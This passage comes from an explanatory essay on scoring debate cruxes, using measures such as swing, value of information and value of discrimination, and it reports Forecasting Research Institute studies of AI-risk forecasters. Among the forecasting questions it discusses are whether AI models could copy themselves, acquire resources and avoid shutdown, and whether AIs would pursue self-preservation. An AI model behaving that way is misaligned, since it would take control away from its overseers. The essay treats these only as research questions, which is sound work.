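It fails if the judge also learns something else that matters from the argument. Suppose a debater uses the timetable to prove that the buses are frequent. Ridership would rise in 40 of the 50 cities with frequent buses, so the judge's credence in C1 again goes from 0.50 to 0.80. But the left-hand column of the earlier table now applies, where the credence in V is 0.88 if C1 is true and 0.72 if it is false. The judge's new credence in V is therefore 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.72, or about 0.85, instead of the 0.72 that Jeffrey's rule gives.

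Rigidity can also fail in the other direction. A debater might raise the judge's credence in C1 by describing a city where free buses became so popular that nobody could get on them. The judge would then be more confident that ridership would rise, but less confident that this would be good. If the credence in C1 rose to 0.80, P(V|C1) fell from 0.80 to 0.60, and P(V|not C1) stayed at 0.40, the credence in V would be 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.56. The defender of free buses would have persuaded the judge about ridership but reduced the judge's credence in V.

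Philosophers have no generally accepted rule for combining partial belief with subjunctive supposition. Gebharter and colleagues propose cutting the claim off from its causes and then raising its probability. For this judge, holding the bus service fixed and setting the probability of C1 to 0.80 gives 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.52, or about 0.65.

### Reasons and indicators

A claim can move a judge either as a reason, which would help make the verdict right, or as an indicator, which is a sign that the verdict is right. For example, the claim that free buses would save poor families money is a reason to abolish fares. The claim that most transport economists favour abolition is an indicator, since their approval doesn't itself save anyone money. Learning of their approval could still move the judge a long way, because the economists presumably have relevant expertise.

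Some claims are both evidence about whether a policy is good and facts that affect what happens to it. If most residents support free buses, their support suggests that the policy is good and also makes the next council less likely to reverse it.

Rosenberg and colleagues found an example of an indicator. They divided participants into a group concerned about AI and a group sceptical of the danger, and tested how much each group would learn about the risk from various events by 2030. For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

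The median member of the concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Their question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would say that their own estimates had halved. The median member put the chance of this at 20% and would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6% if it happened.

Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and their median estimate was 0.1%. Their question was whether the median superforecaster from an earlier tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from 0.4% in 2022. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and would raise their own estimate to 1% if it happened. If the alignment researchers changed their minds, the median sceptic would not change their estimate.

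There is a good case for calling these questions cruxes, because a fall from 25% to 6% is large. The fall need not reflect blind deference. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that participants expected their peers to change their minds only in response to surprising new information, although it has not tested this against the possibility that participants would simply defer. Someone who hears that several careful researchers have halved their estimates learns that something important probably happened, even without knowing what.

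The objection is that the researchers' opinions do not themselves make AI much safer or more dangerous. If they had all halved their estimates because of the same arithmetic mistake, nobody who knew about it should feel reassured. Two debaters who argued over whether five people will change their minds might also get better at predicting those people without learning anything about AI. CFAR values a double crux because it gives two people a question to investigate together, but a question about the researchers' opinions leaves most of the investigation to someone else.

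The peer question is a crux under the definition used here, which depends only on what would move the judge. But it is a poor subject for a debate, because it stands in for whatever would have changed the peers' minds. An experimenter who finds a crux of this kind should ask the judge what the peers might have discovered, and test those claims instead. If the peers' reaction makes no further difference to a judge who already knows about the discovery, their opinion was only an indicator.

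A referee's ruling is also an indicator, and its effect depends on who the referee is. Another of the study's questions was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to AI alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide. A "yes" would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that these answers may mostly reflect how closely participants expect the panel's opinion to track the real risk.

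### Settling a claim about values

It is harder to say what a judge should imagine when the claim is about values. For example, two debaters might argue about whether a city should make cyclists wear helmets, and one of them might claim that liberty outweighs welfare here. The experimenter then tells the judge to suppose that this claim is settled.

A judge who is unsure whether cyclists' freedom matters more than the injuries that helmets would prevent can treat the claim much like C1. They imagine concluding, after careful thought, that freedom matters more, and they report their credence in the helmet law on that basis. A judge who is certain that the injuries matter more is like Ramsey's person who is sure that p is false. They can work out what would follow from a principle they reject, but this does not show that their own verdict is open to change.

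The subjunctive question is even stranger, because the judge has to keep every fact about the city the same and change only which value counts for more. Most moral philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so there may be no such situation to imagine. A judge might make sense of the question by picturing very uncomfortable helmets or very few accidents, but would then be answering a question about different facts.

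Another judge might imagine that their own values had changed. A judge who says "If I cared more about liberty, I would oppose the law" is predicting how they would vote, and the prediction can be true even if they think that vote would be a mistake. Similarly, a judge could predict that a drug would make them believe bus ridership would rise, without taking this as evidence that it would.

A referee can settle some questions surrounding a value claim, such as how many injuries helmets prevent, how many people would give up cycling, and whose liberty is at stake. The referee can also instruct the judge to put personal freedom first for the exercise. The judge's verdict under that instruction shows whether the verdict depends on that priority. But the judge can follow the instruction without believing that freedom should come first, so the resulting shift is a poor prediction of how far a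 good argument for liberty would move them.

The referee cannot work out which of the two values matters more by counting injuries. A ruling on that question would sway only a judge who thought the referee wiser about morals, and it would then be an indicator, like the opinion of the expert panel. The experimenter can at least choose a claim that leaves the judge something to decide. "Liberty outweighs welfare here" nearly restates the verdict. "Adults should be free to take risks that mainly endanger themselves" is more useful, because the judge must still decide whether cycling without a helmet is such a risk.

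## Measuring a claim by the value of learning whether it is true

C2, the claim that the city would not cut bus service, has a larger swing than C1, the claim that ridership would rise by a fifth (0.50 against 0.40). But the bus-fare judge is already 95% sure of C2, so checking it would probably raise their credence in abolishing fares by only 0.025. If C2 turned out to be false, their credence would fall by 0.475. The expected size of the shift from checking C2 is therefore 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.475, or a little under 0.05. Checking C1 would shift their credence by 0.20 whether it turned out to be true or false.

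Rosenberg and colleagues asked AI sceptics questions like this, including whether AIs would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. If that happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they gave it only about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag, and acknowledge that some people would call it a crux. A red flag is worth watching for, but two debaters would usually do better to argue about something else.

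The value of information (VOI) of a claim allows for this by weighting each change the judge might make by how likely the judge thinks it is. The idea comes from decision theory, and Dai and colleagues cite work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer from 1961 and by Ronald Howard from 1966. To calculate VOI, an experimenter has to decide what the judge gains by learning something, which could be a better chance of giving the right verdict or less uncertainty about what it is.

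### More correct verdicts

Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. The bus-fare judge accepts abolition with a confidence of 0.60, and so expects to be right with probability 0.60. The decision value of a claim is how much that probability would rise, on average, if the judge learned whether the claim was true before giving a verdict.

If the judge learns that ridership would rise by a fifth, they accept abolition and have a 0.80 chance of being right. If they learn that it would not, their credence in abolition falls to 0.40, so they reject it and have a 0.60 chance of being right. The two answers are equally likely, so on average the chance of a correct verdict is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70. Without the answer the chance is 0.60, so the decision value of C1 is 0.10.

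The extra 0.10 comes entirely from the cases where the judge changes the verdict. Among 100 cities that look just like this one to the judge, ridership would not rise that much in 50. Abolition is the wrong policy in 30 of those and the right one in 20. If the judge switches to "reject" in all 50, the verdict becomes right in 30 cities and wrong in 20, a net gain of 10 correct verdicts per 100 cities.

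If the judge learns whether C2 is true, they will accept if the service is safe and reject if it is not. Their average chance of being right is then 0.95 × 0.625 + 0.05 × 0.875 = 0.6375, a gain of 0.0375 over their current 0.60. If they learn whether C3 is true, that fares fall mainly on the poor, they will accept either way. Their average chance of being right stays at 0.50 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.53 = 0.60, so C3 has no decision value.

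The same is true of any claim that cannot flip the verdict. A judge who would give the same verdict after either answer has, on average, exactly the chance of being right that they have now, because the law of total probability makes the two conditional credences average out to the present one. If one answer does flip the verdict, then

decision value = probability of that answer × (chance that the new verdict is right − chance that the old one is right)

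where both chances are the ones the judge would have after hearing that answer. For C1 this is 0.50 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10, and for C2 it is 0.05 × (0.875 − 0.125) = 0.0375. The result is never negative, since a judge who learns something irrelevant can keep the old verdict.

Decision value also gives little weight to the trivial cruxes that appear when a verdict is close. The judge at 0.51 would reverse the verdict on learning that the ticket machines will not need replacing, but the value of learning whether they will is only 0.50 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.01.

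Mistakes in one direction may be worse than mistakes in the other. A council that accepts abolition only above 0.65 behaves as if keeping fares were worth 0, abolishing them rightly were worth 0.35 and abolishing them wrongly were worth −0.65, so abolition is worth the council's credence in it minus 0.65. A council that shares the judge's credences would keep fares for now. Learning that C1 is true would make abolition worth 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15, and the chance of learning that is 0.5, so C1 has a value of 0.075. Confirming C3 would raise the credence to 0.67, which now gives C3 a value of 0.01. C2 has no value.

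### Less uncertainty

If the council will combine the judge's credence with other evidence, the difference between 0.60 and 0.67 could matter even if the verdict stays the same, but decision value doesn't measure it. The alternative is to measure how much learning whether the claim is true would reduce the judge's uncertainty.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a judge whose credence in V is p, it is

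H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A judge whose probability is 0.50 has the maximum uncertainty, 1 bit, and a judge at 0 or 1 has none. The bus-fare judge, at 0.60, has 0.971 bits, while a judge at 0.97 has only 0.19.

One also needs a measure of how far an answer moves the judge. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. If the judge's credence goes from p to r, the divergence of the new credence from the old one is

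D(r, p) = r × log(r/p) + (1 − r) × log[(1 − r)/(1 − p)]

Suppose we score a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so that a perfect forecast scores 0 and a worse one scores below 0. The divergence is how much the judge, whose credence is now r, would expect to lose by submitting the old credence p instead. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, therefore describe the VOI of a claim as the improvement in this score that someone expects from learning whether the claim is true.

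For C1, the two divergences are:

- if true: 0.80 × log(0.80/0.60) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.40) = 0.332 − 0.200 = 0.132 bits
- if false: 0.40 × log(0.40/0.60) + 0.60 × log(0.60/0.40) = −0.234 + 0.351 = 0.117 bits

The judge thinks both answers equally likely, so the expected divergence is 0.1245 bits. That is C1's uncertainty-based VOI.

Learning whether V itself is true would remove all 0.971 bits of the judge's uncertainty, the most that any information could remove. Dividing C1's VOI by this maximum gives its percentage of maximum VOI (POM VOI), which is 0.1245 / 0.971 = 12.8%. On average, learning about ridership would remove about an eighth of the judge's uncertainty about V.

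For C2, the divergence is 0.0019 bits if the claim is true and 0.705 bits if it is false. The second number is over five times as large as either of C1's, but its weight is only 0.05. The weighted average is 0.0371 bits, or 3.8% of the maximum. For C3, it is 0.0148 bits, or 1.5%.

| Claim | Swing | Expected size of shift | Decision value | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: ridership would rise by a fifth | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 12.8% |
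| C2: the city would not cut bus service | 0.50 | 0.0475 | 0.0375 | 3.8% |
| C3: fares fall mainly on the poor | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0 | 1.5% |

C2 has the larger swing but less than a third of C1's score. (C4, which nearly restates the verdict, would beat both easily.)

C2 and C3 are in a different order in the third column. The judge expects C3 to move them further on average, but C2 has the higher POM VOI because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, as Dai and colleagues show for small shifts. One large shift therefore counts for more than many small ones. Dai and colleagues also cite Jonathan Nelson's 2005 survey of ways to measure how useful a question is, including the expected size of the shift, and note that these measures can rank the same questions differently.

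Another measure in that survey uses likelihood ratios, which show how strongly an answer counts as evidence once it is known. Refuting C2 would divide the odds of V by 10.5, while refuting C1 would divide them by only 2.25, so C2 is a much better question by that standard. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published an article on these debates, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. According to Dai and colleagues, the article objects that likelihood ratios ignore how probable the crux is, and chooses VOI because it covers both the size of a change and its probability.

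Percentages of initial uncertainty make it possible to compare judges who start with different amounts of it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and someone who puts it at 0.1% has about 0.011. Measured in bits, even the best possible question for the second person would look worthless next to an ordinary question for the first. Percentages also don't depend on the base of the logarithm. But they can make a question look more valuable than it is, since 10% of 0.011 bits is still almost nothing.

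All these scores depend on the judge's credence in the claim, which may be badly wrong. A debater who has seen a draft budget with many cuts to the bus service should bring up C2, however little the judge expects to learn from it. The swing is a better guide for that debater, because it shows how much the judge would move if the evidence were good enough.

### Surprise and certainty match only on average

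The name "uncertainty-based" fits a score built from divergences because the expected divergence equals the expected fall in entropy. For C1, the judge's entropy would be 0.722 bits if the claim were true and 0.971 if it were false. These average 0.846, which is 0.1245 bits below the present 0.971 (calculated before rounding).

In an appendix on the technical details, McCaslin and colleagues go further and equate the two for a single resolution, so that the divergence after a "yes" would be the fall in entropy after a "yes". This is a mistake, as C1 shows:

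| | Divergence | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| C1 turns out true (0.60 to 0.80) | 0.132 bits | 0.249 bits |
| C1 turns out false (0.60 to 0.40) | 0.117 bits | 0 bits |
| Average | 0.1245 bits | 0.1245 bits |

On learning that ridership would not rise, the judge goes from leaning 60–40 one way to 60–40 the other. The verdict flips, but the judge is exactly as uncertain as before, so measuring only entropy would miss the change.

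Dai and colleagues give the exact relation:

fall in entropy = divergence + log[p/(1 − p)] × (r − p)

For C1, the logarithm is 0.585 and the shift is 0.20 up or down, so the last term adds or subtracts 0.117. This term averages to zero because the expected upward and downward shifts balance. In the paper's example, someone is 90% sure that a candidate will win an election, then drops to 50% after a scandal. Their entropy rises by 0.531 bits, so by that measure they have lost information, whereas the divergence is positive, at 0.737 bits.

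The slip does not affect POM VOI, which averages over both answers. It would matter to anyone who sees only one answer, as Dai and colleagues do with their market prices. They therefore use the divergence for each crux and average it over 293 questions, which gives an estimate for each language model that wrote the cruxes but not for any individual crux. The best of their eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, and picking the best moment with hindsight would have scored 0.129.

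The wording of a crux can greatly change such a score. Traders in one market were betting on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. When French police arrested two suspects, the price rose from about 0.24 to about 0.43. Five models' cruxes were about whether there would be an arrest or something close to it, and each scored 0.135 bits. A sixth model's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and that crux scored 0.002 bits.

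### When two judges disagree

VOI concerns one person. When two judges disagree about the verdict, the Forecasting Research Institute's value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much closer settling a claim is expected to bring them. It is the judges' current disagreement minus their expected disagreement after the claim is settled.

Suppose a second judge heard the bus-fare debate and rejected abolition, giving it a credence of 0.30. This judge gives C1 a probability of 0.20, and their credence in abolition would rise to 0.70 if they learned that ridership would rise by a fifth and fall to 0.20 if they learned that it wouldn't. C1 is a double crux for the two judges, because both would accept abolition if they learned that C1 was true and reject it if they learned that C1 was false.

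The first step is to measure how far apart they are. McCaslin and colleagues consider how much each person would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. Each of these gains is a divergence. Adding them together gives a measure that treats both people alike, and it simplifies to

disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

where a and b are the two credences. This formula reproduces the percentages that Rosenberg and colleagues published for the pairs discussed below. For the two bus-fare judges it gives:

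- now: (0.60 − 0.30) × (0.585 + 1.222) = 0.542 bits
- if C1 is true: (0.80 − 0.70) × (2.000 − 1.222) = 0.078 bits
- if C1 is false: (0.40 − 0.20) × (−0.585 + 2.000) = 0.283 bits

Averaging the last two requires a single probability for C1, but the judges have different ones. McCaslin and colleagues combine them by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The first judge's odds are 1 and the second's are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The product is 0.25, so the combined odds are 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of one third.

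The expected disagreement is therefore 1/3 × 0.078 + 2/3 × 0.283 = 0.215 bits. The VOD is 0.542 − 0.215, or about 0.33 bits, which is 60% of the original disagreement. The institute calls this 60% the percentage of maximum VOD.

The gap between the two credences would shrink by an expected 44%, not 60%. The gap is 0.30 now, and would be 0.10 if C1 were true and 0.20 if it were false, so its expected size with the same weights is 0.167. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer the logarithmic scale because many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities, and they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more important than one from 15% to 18%.

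VOD is negative when the two people would probably end up further apart. The institute calls a claim with a negative VOD a divergent crux, and one with a positive VOD a convergent crux.

### The scores that forecasters produced

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics took part for eight weeks. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other group every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

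Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, asking participants to spend about ten minutes on each, and then asked for about an hour's work on each of four more detailed questions. Participants gave the probability of each event and their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. In one of their illustrations, someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, gives an event a 35% chance, and would put catastrophe at 28% if the event occurred. Their probability if it doesn't occur must then be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. Calculating this figure spares participants a third difficult question, but it also makes their numbers fit the law of total probability automatically, so the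 fit is no evidence that their views were consistent.

The scores were low. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, the highest median POM VOI was 2.43% in the concerned group and 1.15% among the sceptics. Both scores came from questions about whether respected peers would change their minds. Each participant's own best question scored higher, with a median of 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics.

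A claim that could cut someone's estimate by three quarters may still score only about 5%, meaning that learning whether it is true would remove, on average, about a twentieth of their uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. This person would put the risk at 6.2% if the claim were true and 29.7% if it were false. By comparison, the 12.8% for C1 is very high, mainly because the invented judge has no idea what would happen to ridership and cares a good deal about it.

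Six questions scored zero for the median member of both groups. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and another was whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them. People who argue about AI often bring up these subjects, but learning the answers would not change the typical participant's estimate. Some of the zeros may be due to poor wording. Both groups thought it important whether AIs would seek resources and self-preservation as a means to other goals, but two questions on this scored zero while others on much the same theme scored well.

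The researchers then calculated each question's VOD for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best convergent crux was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This question ranked first for 49 pairs, counting both the quick and the detailed versions, and no other question ranked first for more than seven.

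For the detailed version, the median pair were a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Probability of catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

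If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now. The question is convergent only because METR is more likely not to find them, which would reassure Yael. The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22.17% chance that METR finds the abilities, and the VOD is 5.35% of their present disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues report this as an expected fall in the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. They seem to have reduced 22.7 by 5.35%, but that percentage applies to the logarithmic scale. Averaging the two future gaps directly, with the same weights, gives about 21.7. The best shared crux in the project would therefore be expected to narrow this pair's gap by about one percentage point.

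The most divergent question was whether alignment researchers would halve their own estimates. Its median pair was Riley, at 30%, and Claire, at one in a billion. Riley gives the halving a 20% chance, and would go down to 15% if it happened and up to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire gives it a 1% chance and would not move either way. Their combined probability that it will happen is only about 5%, so Riley will probably become more worried while Claire doesn't move, and their disagreement would grow by 10.33% in expectation. This question also had the highest VOI for the concerned group, which shows that the question most useful for learning what would move one judge can also be the one that drives two judges furthest apart.

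McCaslin and colleagues looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for events that would greatly raise their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, which excluded most red flags. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from these interviews. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their minds after either answer.

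The top question, with a mean POM VOI of 6.34%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. The next, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take away many people's basic freedoms by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. The highest-scoring popular question, about whether OpenAI would succeed in making superintelligent AI safe, scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

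With only eight forecasters, these results are preliminary. The popular questions were also a weak comparison, since users of forecasting websites do not choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The 6.34% is a mean and the 2.43% is a median, so the difference is not evidence that interviews work better than eight weeks of collaboration. A few very high scores can raise a mean. In the earlier study, the concerned participants' personal best questions had a median score of 5.29% but a mean of 11.0%.

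### Would a good crux already have done its work?

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to find questions that would reduce the disagreement more. It suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would do this, because otherwise they would already disagree less.

An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows that this need not be true. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that the chance of extinction is 90% if AI causes an economic transformation by 2030, and below 1% if it does not. Alice gives the transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their disagreement today is large, but settling this one question would remove 99.3% of it. Both could be well informed and consistent, and still have to wait until 2030 to find out who was right.

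The institute's explanation is still partly right. Suppose two judges give a claim the same probability. The gap between their credences in the verdict is then the average of the gap they would have if the claim were true and the gap they would have if it were false, weighted by that probability. On average, learning the answer will therefore leave the gap the same size, or widen it if the answer could reverse which judge has the higher credence. VOD likewise cannot be positive for them, so a claim can be a convergent crux only for people who disagree about how likely it is.

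Discussion might remove that kind of disagreement. If the second bus-fare judge came to agree that ridership was as likely as not to rise by a fifth, their credence in abolition would go from 0.30 to 0.45, closing half the gap between the two judges before anyone had measured ridership. People who have already talked through every claim of this sort will have few convergent cruxes left. The institute's explanation therefore works if the participants had come to agree about how likely the events were.

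On the best question, the median concerned participant gave METR a 25% chance of finding the dangerous abilities, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. The VOD was low because the two groups disagreed far more about what the result would imply, and would still have been far apart after either answer. If METR found the abilities, the median sceptic would put the claim under debate at 1% and the median concerned participant would put it at 25%. If it didn't, they would put it at 0.1% and about 23%.

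Rosenberg and colleagues offer other reasons, some of which fit this better. The 70 years between 2030 and 2100 would leave a great deal to argue about, whatever happens by 2030. And people who start at 0.1% cannot coherently expect to move very far from it.

Blake and Yael's expected convergence is also rather one-sided, because only Blake expects the evidence to move Yael closer to Blake's view. Using Yael's own probability of 31.5% for the METR question, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as the current gap. Using Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points.

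An experimenter who finds a low VOD should therefore look at the credences behind it. If two judges assign a claim roughly the same probability, settling it will not reconcile them, even if the claim matters a great deal to both. If they would draw different conclusions from the same answer, as the forecasters would from METR's, the debaters should spend their time on what the claim implies for the verdict.

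## Claims that the test misses or wrongly picks out

### When either of two claims would be enough

A claim can get a low score even though the verdict depends on it. Suppose a new judge hears the bus-fare debate and thinks that abolition is right if free buses would cut traffic or relieve hardship in poor families, and wrong if they would do neither. The judge's credence in each claim is 0.90, and the two claims are independent. Among 100 cities that look just like this one to the judge, free buses would do both in 81, only cut traffic in 9, only relieve hardship in 9, and do neither in 1. The judge's credence that abolition is right is therefore 0.99.

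If this judge learned that traffic would not fall, they would still have a credence of 0.90, because free buses would probably relieve hardship. The traffic claim therefore does not flip the verdict and has a swing of only 0.10, and the same is true of the hardship claim. An experimenter who tests the claims one at a time will find no crux, although together they settle the verdict completely.

This happens only because the judge believes both claims. A judge who agreed about what would make abolition right, but had a credence of 0.10 in each claim, would have a credence of 0.19 that abolition is right and would reject it. Learning that either claim was true would raise that credence to 1, so both claims would pass the flip test.

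Lawyers and philosophers face the same problem when deciding what caused an event. Under the traditional "but for" test, one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of a dry forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a lit match. If either alone was enough to burn the forest down, the forest would still have burned without the other, so the test finds that neither caused the fire.

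Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines it as any case in which something is a cause under a theory of causation but fails the "but for" test, so we need a better theory before we can say what the test missed. Similarly, an experimenter who thinks the flip test has missed the traffic claim needs another criterion for counting that claim as a crux.

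The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test for causes in 1985, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, wrote that most scholars considered it an improvement on the classic account by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. To apply it, you pick a set of conditions that really held and were enough to produce the outcome, then check whether they would still be enough without the one you are interested in. In a forest fire where lightning and a match were each enough to burn the dry wood, you test the lightning by leaving the match out of the set. Lightning and dry wood were enough to burn the forest, and dry wood alone was not, so the lightning was a cause. By the same reasoning, with the lightning left out instead, the match was a cause too.

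Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use equations that give the value of each variable in terms of the others. Their original definition and their 2005 version let you change some other facts before applying the "but for" test. For example, if you suppose that the arsonist dropped no match, the forest burns with the lightning and survives without it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, shows that one can write Wright's test in the same kind of equations, although Wright distrusted them.

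The experimenter can similarly ask the judge to suppose that free buses would not relieve hardship, and then test the traffic claim. The judge would then be at 1 if traffic would fall and at 0 if it wouldn't, so the swing rises from 0.10 to 1.

The drawback is that almost any claim matters under some supposition. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee, and the person who drinks it survives. Under the two earlier definitions, the antidote caused the survival because it would have saved the drinker if the coffee had been poisoned. In the bus-fare debate, a judge who supposed that the city would cut its bus service might care a great deal whether it would give pensioners taxi vouchers, but the original judge thinks such cuts are only 5% likely.

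Halpern therefore revised the definition so that you may hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. The lightning and the match together are now the cause of the fire, and each is only part of the cause. The definition also requires a cause to contain nothing inessential. Otherwise, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

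For a debate, this suggests looking for the smallest sets of claims that would flip the verdict if all the claims in the set were false. For the new judge, the set is the traffic claim and the hardship claim. This is the better repair because it shows the opponent of free buses which claims they would have to refute. It also distinguishes this case from one in which refuting a single claim is enough.

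There can be a great many such sets, though. Halpern discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. No single voter made the difference. The winner would still have won if seven supporters had switched to the other candidate, but not if eight had, and there are 24,310 ways to choose eight of the 17. A judge who relies on a dozen or more small considerations could have nearly as many sets of claims that would flip the verdict. It would be more informative to report how many claims must be removed to flip it, such as eight of 17.

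Sometimes only one of the two claims persuaded the judge. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it just before Billy's would have. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the usual term, preemption, for cases where two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one did. Suppose a judge accepts abolition because of the traffic argument and never thinks about poor families. When the experimenter tells them to suppose that traffic would not fall, they notice the hardship argument and still accept abolition.

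The flip test correctly predicts that refuting the traffic claim would not have changed this judge's verdict, but it doesn't explain why the judge reached that verdict. If the experimenter wants to know why, the judge should give reasons along with the verdict. Halpern similarly adds variables to the forest-fire model that record whether the fire came from the lightning, the match or both. The lightning then becomes a cause in its own right, because without it the fire would have started in a different way. Likewise, refuting the traffic claim would change the judge's stated reasons even if it did not change the verdict.

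### When the judge needs both claims

Now suppose the judge thinks abolition is right only if free buses would both cut traffic and relieve hardship. With the same credences, P(V) is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and it falls to 0 if either claim is false.

| | Either claim is enough | Both claims are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in V now | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Credence in V if traffic would fall | 1 | 0.90 |
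| Credence in V if traffic would not fall | 0.90 | 0 |
| Swing of the traffic claim | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Does it flip the verdict? | No | Yes |
| Decision value | 0 | 0.10 |
| POM VOI | 42% | 40% |

When both claims are needed, each one flips the verdict, so neither is the only crux. Their swings add up to 1.80 rather than 1, so they are not shares of the verdict. Saying the judge's decision is "90% about traffic" would leave only 10% for hardship, which matters just as much.

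This is a problem only for someone who expects a single crux. An experimenter who needs one claim to discuss can choose the one that is more likely to be false. If the judge's credence were 0.95 in the traffic claim and 0.60 in the hardship claim, finding either one false would still flip the verdict, but learning whether the hardship claim is true would have a decision value of 0.40, compared with only 0.05 for the traffic claim.

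POM VOI, in the last row of the table, is the share of the judge's uncertainty that an answer is expected to remove, and it is surprisingly high in both columns. When either claim is enough, learning that traffic would fall takes the judge from 0.99 to 1, removing all remaining doubt. POM VOI therefore finds the claims that the flip test misses, but it barely distinguishes a verdict that would stand without the claim from one that wouldn't. An experimenter who finds a high POM VOI and no flip should suspect that the judge has a second, independent reason for the verdict.

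### Claims that repeat the verdict

C4, the claim that the benefits of abolishing fares exceed the costs, scores best for the original bus-fare judge. Learning whether it is true would move the judge from 0.60 to either 0.98 or 0.03 and remove about 83% of their uncertainty, compared with 12.8% for the ridership claim. But telling two debaters that their disagreement depends on whether the benefits exceed the costs would hardly help them.

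Any scoring formula based on dependence gives the maximum score to a claim that restates the verdict V, because learning whether V is true removes all uncertainty about V. The closer a claim comes to restating V, the closer its score comes to the maximum. The experimenter therefore needs a rule for excluding restatements. For example, when McCaslin and colleagues chose popular forecasting questions to compare with their own, they left out any directly about whether AI would cause human extinction.

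A more general rule is that the judge must be able to assess the claim without first deciding V. To find out whether the benefits of abolition exceed the costs, the judge would have to consider ridership, bus service, the poor and everything else in the debate, and by then would have decided V. As a rough check, the experimenter could show the claim to someone who has not heard the debate and ask what they would need to find out to assess it. They might ask for results from cities that have tried free buses for C1, but they would ask for the whole debate for C4.

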